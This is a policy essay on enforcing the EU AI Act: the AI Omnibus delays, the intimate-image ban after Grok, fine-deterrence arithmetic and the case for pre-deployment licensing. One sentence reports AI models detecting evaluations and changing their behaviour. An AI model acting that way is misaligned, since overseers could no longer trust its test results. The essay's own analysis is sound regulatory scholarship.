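Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which authority would serve as their single contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 cites. No newer public count seems to exist. The figure may make the states look less prepared than they were, because a government can appoint an authority and report it late. Some authorities have evidently begun work, since governments compared experiences of market surveillance and banned practices at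 an AI Board meeting in November 2026.

The Commission does not appear to have opened infringement procedures against the late states. If it sent them letters of formal notice now, it could wait until December 2029 to refer them to the Court of Justice and still meet its target. That is two years after the duties for most high-risk systems begin.

Missing market surveillance authorities are a bigger problem since the AI Omnibus, which requires bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, to go through them to request documents about an AI system. These bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to ask a company directly. Those without such powers depend on a market surveillance authority that may not yet be working.

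### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for high-risk uses would have begun. It delayed those duties by 16 months and the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products by 12 months.

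The European Parliament and Council give two main reasons. The first is that technical standards were late. Standards turn general duties, such as making a system accurate and robust, into specifications that a company can follow and test. Without them, companies would have had to guess what the law required, at greater cost, and authorities in different countries might have judged the same product differently. The second is that many member states had not set up their authorities in time.

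There are reasonable objections to both. Job applicants, borrowers and others have to wait longer for the Act's protection. If a hiring program assesses 50,000 people a month, it will assess 800,000 during the 16 extra months before its provider has to meet the new requirements. Not all of them will be harmed, and discrimination remains illegal in the meantime, but the Act was supposed to make companies look for such problems before using a program on anyone.

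By postponing the rules for the second reason, the EU also rewards governments for missing a deadline, since they were late appointing the authorities meant to enforce those rules. The AI Omnibus calls on the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time for the new dates, but it sets no consequences if these are late again.

The lack of standards is a good reason to postpone duties that depend on technical tests, but a weaker reason to postpone duties that mainly require an organisation to think through its plans and write down the results, such as the fundamental rights impact assessment.

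The postponement also enlarges an exemption for older systems. If a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as it does not change the design significantly. Companies now have 16 more months to make that first sale. Developers update software often, so many will eventually lose the exemption, but the rule gives them a reason to avoid major changes, including ones that would make a system safer.

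Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Police forces that search recorded footage with an older facial recognition system may therefore have more than three and a half years left before the high-risk duties apply to them.

### How fast the EU banned AI-made intimate images

The AI Omnibus also showed that the EU can legislate fairly quickly. Grok began producing sexualised images of real people in large numbers on 29 December 2025, and the ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent took effect just over 11 months later.

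| Step | Date | Days since 29 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament adopts its position on the AI Omnibus | 16 June 2026 | 169 |
| AI Omnibus becomes law | 8 July 2026 | 191 |
| AI Omnibus enters into force | 27 July 2026 | 210 |
| Ban applies | 2 December 2026 | 338 |

By comparison, the AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal to its entry into force. The 338 days are not typical, though, because the Commission had proposed the AI Omnibus 40 days before the scandal, so legislators could add the ban to an existing bill. That bill also had a fixed deadline because the high-risk duties were about to start. The law does not mention Grok and refers more generally to the spread of "nudification" apps, some of which are older, so the scandal may not have been the only reason for the ban.

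Companies had more than a third of the 338 days to prepare after the law entered into force. The ban still took effect before the Commission had decided its case on Grok under the Digital Services Act. Unlike the bans of February 2025, it could be enforced from the day it took effect.

The ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity. It does not apply to partly nude pictures that don't show the intimate parts, so many of the pictures in which Grok put adults in bikinis would fall outside it. Separate rules apply to child sexual abuse material.

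A company breaks the ban if it sells a system for making such images. It also breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make them with its system and it lacks reasonable safeguards. The second rule is the one that matters for a general chatbot. It will be harder to enforce because an authority has to test the filters, compare them with the best that other companies use, and consider how the company responds when people get round them. A company that fixes each loophole after someone reports it could argue that its safeguards are reasonable, even if new loopholes keep appearing.

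Because Grok is part of X, the AI Office would enforce the ban against it. Under the AI Omnibus, the examination of such a system starts with the platform's Digital Services Act risk assessment, but the AI Office can still investigate a breach of the AI Act itself. It does not seem to have opened a case under the ban, which is only a few days old.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

From 2 December 2027, certain organisations will have to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before they start using it. Article 27 of the Act imposes this duty mainly on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess credit or to set the terms of life and health insurance. The organisation has to describe:

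- how, how often and for how long it will use the system;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what harm it could do them;
- how staff will supervise it;
- what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

The deployer must send the results of its fundamental rights impact assessment to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment if the facts change. This duty was originally due to start in August 2026.

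The AI Office published a draft template in November 2026, developed with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The public can comment until 15 January 2027. Under the AI Omnibus, an organisation can reuse parts of the data protection assessment that the GDPR already requires. This avoids duplicate work, but an assessment that focuses on personal data may not adequately cover other rights, such as the freedom to protest.

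The assessment could shorten enforcement delay in two ways. An authority would learn about a risky system around the time its use begins, instead of waiting for a journalist or campaign group to discover it. In the SyRI case, about four years passed between the start of the data matching and the lawsuit. A missing assessment is also easy to prove, as in the TikTok Lite case, and an inadequate one helped Ed Bridges win against South Wales Police.

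But the organisation assesses itself and doesn't need the authority's approval to go ahead. A police force could submit a poor assessment and start using the system the same day. The duty to assess is not among those the Act lists as carrying a fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover, so each state has to set its own penalty for skipping it. An authority that receives hundreds of assessments also needs staff to read them.

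## Whether enforcement after the fact can govern fast deployment

The AI Act allows fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover, but a company can still profit from breaking the law if it earns enough before it has to stop. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion earns €20 million a month from an unlawful AI system and has a 30 per cent chance of paying the maximum fine of €700 million. If the system runs for more than ten and a half months, the company can expect to profit even after accounting for the fine. The Commission's first case against X took almost 24 months. Enforcement after the fact can therefore govern a fast deployment only if the authorities can stop the deployment long before they finish the case, and even an early stop comes too late to prevent some harms.

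### Becker's theory of fines

The theory behind this calculation is in Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of an essay that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968. Becker assumes that people break the law if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. The expected value of an offence to the offender is:

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the chance of conviction, and U is how much a given income is worth to the offender. For a company that cares only about its average profit, the formula reduces to Y − p × f. The punishment deters the company if p × f is greater than Y.

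In this model, a heavier fine can make up for a lower chance of conviction. Governments may prefer heavier fines because investigators and courts cost money, while a fine only transfers it. But EU law caps most fines, so regulators cannot keep raising them. Becker also cites two studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, in which the chance of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than the severity of the punishment did. Companies may respond differently from the offenders in those studies, but the finding is a reason to doubt that larger fines can replace more investigators.

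Becker wanted the fine to equal the harm done plus the cost of catching the offender, and to be higher if some offenders escape. With a 30 per cent chance of conviction, it would have to be more than three times the harm. He thought such fines would make it unnecessary to order companies to stop restricting competition. Companies would stop by themselves if the practice did more harm than it earned them, and if it earned more, society would be better off letting them continue and pay the fine.

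That reasoning suits pollution better than fundamental rights. EU law forbids an employer to discriminate even if it pays for the damage. To deter a prohibited practice, the fine has to exceed the company's gain from it, even if the harm a court can measure is small.

### Shavell's four factors

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause, with direct regulation of dangerous activities. The better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for all the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. Fines imposed after an AI system is deployed have many of the same strengths and weaknesses as liability.

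Developers usually know more than regulators about their training data, test results and the cost of making a product safer. This favours liability, because a company that has to pay for harm can look for the cheapest way to prevent it, while a regulator might prescribe the wrong precaution. The advantage disappears when a system's purpose makes it unlawful, because a regulator doesn't need to understand the software to object to the police identifying everyone at a peaceful march.

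A large technology company can pay hundreds of millions of euros, but a start-up with few assets can also reach millions of people, and it has little reason to worry about damages it could never pay. Becker agrees that fines are not enough when the harm exceeds the offender's resources. Collecting payment is also a problem when a company's assets are out of European regulators' reach, as Clearview's are.

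Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to demand precautions. But according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which examines insurance for developers of the most advanced AI, insurers can regulate only as far as the law makes their customers liable. If nobody has to compensate people who stayed away from a protest, no insurer has a financial reason to prevent that harm.

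The chance of escaping a lawsuit is probably the strongest of the four reasons to regulate AI in advance. Job applicants may never learn that a program marked them down, and those who do may each have lost too little to justify a lawsuit, even though the total harm is large. Regulators can investigate without a claimant, but they also have to find the system first.

Liability is usually cheaper to administer than prior review, because courts deal only with disputes, while prior review also covers harmless systems. The difference is smaller for systems with tens of millions of European users, since few companies have such products and reviewing them would cost little per person protected.

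Shavell thinks societies are broadly sensible to leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and to regulate serious health and environmental hazards directly. AI poses both kinds of risk. If a shopping assistant orders the wrong shoes, the mistake resembles an ordinary accident, and the customer will notice it. A hidden program that sorts benefit claimants is more like an odourless pollutant, because the people it affects may not know about it.

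### Adding delay to the sum

Neither the size of a fine nor the chance of paying it is enough to predict whether it deters, because the gain grows with time. If a company gains g a month for L months and expects a fine F with probability p, the fine deters it only if:

p × F × d > g × L

The discount d is 1 if the company pays at once and smaller if it pays later. In the opening example, p × F is 0.3 × €700 million, or €210 million, which the company earns in 10.5 months.

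The 30 per cent chance is invented, but a regulator need not be weak to face such odds. If the authority has an 80 per cent chance of discovering the breach, 70 per cent of then imposing the fine, 80 per cent of winning the appeal and 67 per cent of collecting the money, its overall chance of collecting a fine for the breach is about 30 per cent.

| System runs for | Company gains | Chance of paying €700 million needed to deter | Fine needed if the chance is 30% |
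|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | €60 million | 9% | €200 million |
| 10.5 months | €210 million | 30% | €700 million |
| 24 months | €480 million | 69% | €1.6 billion |
| 36 months | €720 million | Impossible | €2.4 billion |

After 35 months the company has earned €700 million, so even a certain fine would no longer deter it.

Discounting affects the limit less than the growing gain does, unless an appeal delays payment for years. If the company could earn 10 per cent a year on its money and paid the fine on the day it stopped, the limit would fall only from 10.5 months to 10.1. If it paid four and a half years after launch, the limit would fall to about seven months.

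The example favours regulators because it assumes the maximum fine. X's first fine under the Digital Services Act was €120 million. If the company in the example expected a fine of that size with the same 30 per cent chance, the fine would stop deterring it after less than two months. But the calculation leaves out lost customers, legal costs and reputational damage, which may worry managers more than the fine. It also leaves out users and data that the company gained through the breach and may keep after the breach ends.

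### What orders, repayment and daily penalties change

An interim order limits the gain. Suppose the system would otherwise run for 36 months, but a regulator can stop it after two if the company is caught. The company would then earn €40 million before the order and still face the €700 million fine. A chance of being caught of about 52 per cent would be enough to deter it, whereas without the order even certain detection would not. At 30 per cent the company would still expect a profit of €306 million, because it would probably escape both the order and the fine. An early order protects people whenever a regulator issues one, but it deters other companies only if they expect regulators to act often.

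A regulator could also make the company repay its gains on top of the fine. This would not remove the incentive completely, because the company keeps its gains if nobody catches it. With a 30 per cent chance of being caught, repayment extends the limit from 10.5 months to 15.

The most direct answer to delay is a fine that grows with the length of the breach. If the company owed €70 million for every month of the breach and had a 30 per cent chance of paying, its expected fine would be €21 million a month, slightly more than it earned. It would then have no financial reason to start the breach, however long the case took.

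| Sanction | Longest breach it deters if the chance is 30% | If the chance is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of €700 million | 10.5 months | 21 months |
| The same fine plus repayment of gains | 15 months | 52.5 months |
| €70 million for each month of the breach | No limit | No limit |

Over 36 months, such a fine would come to €2.5 billion, far above the 7 per cent cap, so the EU would have to change the law. A fine that large could also punish a company for the regulator's delay. The EU could limit this unfairness by stopping the fine from growing once the company suspends the disputed feature, without requiring it to admit a breach.

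The AI Act already has daily penalties for companies that disobey an AI Office order about a system. For this company, the maximum is about €42 million a month, twice its gain. The Office already knows about the breach, so the penalty should be enough to make the company obey an order, but it does not cover the months before the order.

### Why the sum fits governments badly

A government often breaks EU law to win political support, which can't be valued in euros per month. Taxpayers, including the people whose rights the government violated, pay the fine instead of the ministers who made the decision.

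Politicians may also discount the future much more steeply than companies do. When Hungary's parliament extended facial recognition in March 2025, the next election was about 13 months away. A fine for the breach itself would have taken years, so there was almost no chance of one before the election. Interim penalties can come sooner, but Poland kept mining at Turów while incurring a penalty of €500,000 a day.

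Removing the benefit of unlawful AI use may work better than punishing it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) reviews a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues that includes voiding some official decisions if an AI system produced them unlawfully. If courts cancelled every penalty based on an unlawful face match, the police would gain little by using facial recognition to search for protesters. But people who feared the cameras might still stay at home, which would be enough of a benefit for a government that wanted to discourage protests.

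### Harm that no later payment repairs

Someone who stays away from a march cannot attend it after the judgment. Courts can't easily compensate such people, because nobody knows who they are. Their absence has also weakened the march's political effect. The harm from copied face data is similarly hard to undo. People can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password, and even if Clearview deleted every photograph, its customers could keep the results they had already saved.

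Becker accepts that no amount of money can compensate for some crimes. Malgieri and Pasquale make the same point about AI in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023) and treat it as a reason to require permission before deployment.

Irreparable harm is a strong reason to act early, but it does not by itself justify requiring a licence for every risky system. When a system is clearly unlawful from the start, a ban and a quick court order could prevent the same harm without making other companies wait. Delaying a useful system can also cause irreparable harm. If an authority takes a year to approve software that detects a disease earlier, some patients will permanently lose a chance of treatment. The argument for licensing is most convincing for systems whose benefits can wait, such as a program for identifying jaywalkers.

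### The case for control before deployment

Scherer doubts that the law can rely only on acting after harm occurs, as he explains in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). One of his examples is C-Path, a machine-learning program for examining breast cancer samples. It found that the tissue around a tumour predicted the course of the disease better than the cancer cells did, contrary to prevailing medical opinion. Developers want AI to find such unexpected answers, but a system that can do so may also cause unexpected harm. If a system keeps learning after its sale, a court might decide that its later experience caused the harm and that the designer could not have foreseen it. The victim might then get no compensation. People may also find it hard to regain control of a system that can adapt.

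In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski (2023) finds that lawmakers in both the EU and the United States have responded to the limits of liability by regulating risks. But in *The Developing Law of AI*, Kaminski warns that risk regulation tends to improve a technology without addressing whether anyone should use it at all. South Wales Police tested its facial recognition software for bias and resumed using it, but better accuracy did not settle whether the police should be scanning crowds. Kaminski wants regulators to do more than require impact assessments.

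Malgieri and Pasquale propose the strictest form of control, under which a high-risk system would be illegal until its provider had shown a public authority that the system was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate for its purpose and correctable. The authority would publish at least a summary of the provider's case, and licence fees could help pay for its staff. The AI Act, by contrast, lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own systems. Malgieri and Pasquale argue that without prior approval, regulators have to investigate companies that are much richer and can treat small fines as a cost of doing business.

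They also describe a "double bind" in which, once many people depend on an unlawful app, a regulator harms them whether it blocks the app or leaves it running. Their examples are Italy's orders in early 2023 against ChatGPT and Replika, a virtual companion app. The evidence for serious harm is limited. One of the press reports they cite is about users whose Replika companions had suddenly begun to reject them sexually, which was a change in the product rather than a national block. Italian programmers' output recovered within days of the ChatGPT block. Still, the problem is likely to grow as people rely on AI for work, medical advice or company.

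### The case against it, and the replies

A prior review delays lawful systems as well as unlawful ones. Suppose 100 companies each want to launch a system, and five of the systems are unlawful. A review takes six months and makes no mistakes. Without it, the authorities need 24 months to stop each unlawful system. The review prevents 5 × 24 = 120 months of unlawful use and 95 × 6 = 570 months of lawful use. It is worthwhile only if a month of unlawful use does at least 4.75 times as much harm as a month of lawful use does good.

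| Share of systems that are unlawful | Time to stop one without a review | Unlawful use prevented | Lawful use lost | Harm-to-benefit ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 months | 120 months | 570 months | 4.75 |
| 5% | 3 months | 15 months | 570 months | 38 |
| 50% | 24 months | 1,200 months | 300 months | 0.25 |

The need for licensing therefore depends partly on enforcement delay. If regulators could stop unlawful systems within three months, licensing would be much harder to justify. Licensing makes more sense for a narrow class of dangerous uses than for AI in general.

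Supporters of licensing can accept this, since they do not propose to license everything at once. In *From Transparency to Justification*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2022) suggest starting with the largest firms' most troubling practices and extending the rules to smaller firms gradually, if at all. Their later paper gives the example of a threshold for systems that more than one million people use or are affected by. This would spare small developers. But a service that gains 10 million accounts in six weeks passes one million in less than five days. The authority would then have to either let it run during the review or block a product that people had begun to rely on, which is the same double bind. A better threshold would limit how many users a company could reach without a licence, so that it had to apply before passing that limit.

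Another objection is that nobody knows all the risks at launch. Hernandez Delgado points to experiments in which AI models recognised that researchers were testing them and changed their behaviour, so passing a test does not guarantee good behaviour later. Reviewers can also focus on the wrong risks. In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri (2025) argues that the AI Act's focus on measurable risks suits problems such as algorithmic bias but neglects chatbots' effect on public debate. He considers the Digital Services Act better suited to that problem.

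Scherer acknowledges that regulating AI in advance is difficult. Developers can work without attracting attention, in many places at once, on separate components that outsiders cannot easily inspect. This is less true of today's largest models, which need huge data centres, but it still describes many of the companies that build products on them. Scherer ends by proposing a compromise in which liability would be stricter for some AI systems than for others. This indirect form of regulation would give companies a financial reason to choose safer designs without banning the rest.

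Supporters of checks before launch can reply that authorities should look for known risks even if they cannot predict every failure. For example, before a hiring program is launched, an authority can check whether it rejects more women than men. The authority would still need to act after deployment on failures it could not predict.

Prior rules also help only if they take effect in time. The EU has already postponed the AI Act's main high-risk duties to December 2027. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 29 European experts, who broadly agreed that keeping AI rules effective would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on the rules' scope or technical detail. This evidence is modest, because the researchers had invited 203 people, and only two from industry answered the first round and one the second. Expert opinion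 also doesn't prove what works. But the finding is consistent with what happened to the AI Act's original bans, which applied for 18 months before the Act's own investigation procedures did.

O'Keefe and colleagues want certification before deployment most of all for AI systems used in government, where legal immunities can prevent victims from getting compensation. But the state would often be licensing its own systems. Hungary's parliament openly authorised facial recognition at banned marches, and a licensing office under the same government would probably have approved it. Certification can restrain a determined government only if the reviewer is one that the government cannot overrule, such as an independent court or an EU body.

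### Staged release and automatic suspension

*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) distinguishes the stage of development that a rule covers from the stage at which a regulator checks compliance. The stages are before training, between training and deployment, and after deployment. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply mostly before deployment, but authorities will usually check compliance afterwards. A regulator could also do the reverse and test a trained system before launch to predict how it will treat people after launch.

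Staged release spreads these checks over time. A company could offer a system to 100,000 people for three months and expand only after passing a review. That would limit exposure before expansion to 300,000 account-months, compared with 22.5 million for the service that reaches 10 million accounts in six weeks. TikTok Lite's rewards programme offers some evidence for this approach, because it ran in only two EU countries and was easy to withdraw.

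A small trial can miss rare harms, though. If a fault seriously harms one user in a million each month, a three-month trial with 100,000 users has about a 26 per cent chance of revealing at least one case. With 10 million users, the same fault would harm about ten people a month. Staged release is also unsuitable for a practice that is already illegal.

Automatic suspension could deal with some faults that a trial misses. Liu proposes that companies report their use of AI robots in a standard form, and that governments decide in advance what would trigger intervention. Liu is mainly concerned with jobs, but the same method could protect rights. A company might have to suspend a system if its risk assessment was overdue, or if the system exceeded a permitted number of users or a set error rate.

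Financial regulation provides a partial model. Hernandez Delgado notes that investment funds in Spain and authorised unit trusts in the United Kingdom need a regulator's approval before they can operate, and that the British regulator can later suspend or withdraw it. The appeal for AI is that the company would know in advance which changes, such as major retraining, required a new review. But these powers show only that such a system is legally workable. A regulator or judge decided each of Europe's urgent AI orders, so those cases provide no evidence about automatic triggers.

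Triggers would also create new problems. The company usually controls the data that would set them off, and competitors might file false complaints to force a suspension. A missing document is a safer trigger than a disputed error rate because both sides can check it quickly. But it would catch only companies that neglected their paperwork and would miss a harmful product that was well documented.

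### Evidence, deadlines and the burden of proof

A duty to preserve evidence makes it harder to escape a fine. If it raised the company's chance of paying from 30 to 50 per cent, the €700 million fine would deter a breach lasting up to 17.5 months instead of 10.5. The Commission told X to keep its internal documents on Grok ten days after the image-editing feature appeared, long before it could have proved a breach. Such an order places little burden on a company and does not block anything lawful. For facial recognition, the duty should cover records of who searched for whom and why, but not the face of every passer-by, because keeping those would be a new violation of privacy.

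Deadlines for regulators are useful but easy to overrate. From April 2027, authorities will normally have 15 months to investigate cross-border GDPR cases. A company with an annual turnover of €10 billion that earned €20 million a month from an infringement would make €300 million in that time. The GDPR's cap of 4 per cent of turnover would limit its fine to €400 million, so the fine would deter it only if it expected at least a 75 per cent chance of paying the maximum. In a complex case with a 27-month limit, it would earn €540 million, and even the maximum fine would not deter it.

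The consequence of missing a deadline matters as much as the deadline's length. If the case lapses when an authority runs out of time, the company has a reason to slow the investigation down. If the company loses automatically, it is penalized for the authority's failure. The AI Act has a more sensible default for national measures, which extend across the EU unless somebody objects in time. Inaction by other authorities then speeds up protection, but only after one authority has acted.

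Reversing the burden of proof can save more time, because the company has to produce information that a regulator would otherwise spend months looking for. Malgieri and Pasquale propose presuming high-risk models unlawful until their developers justify them. European authorities and courts have sometimes done something similar in individual cases. The Commission treated TikTok's missing risk assessment as reason enough to threaten a suspension. In *Glukhin*, the European Court of Human Rights concluded that Russia had used facial recognition even though the Russian government would not confirm it.

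A company may be unable to prove that its system will never treat anyone unfairly, and it is harsh to fine a company hundreds of millions of euros merely because it failed to prove its innocence. These objections are weaker for a temporary stop. A regulator could require the company to justify a risky feature within days and suspend it if the company offered no serious answer, but still have to prove the breach before imposing a fine. The suspension would deprive the company of some months of income even if it later won, but would spare people those months of exposure if it lost.
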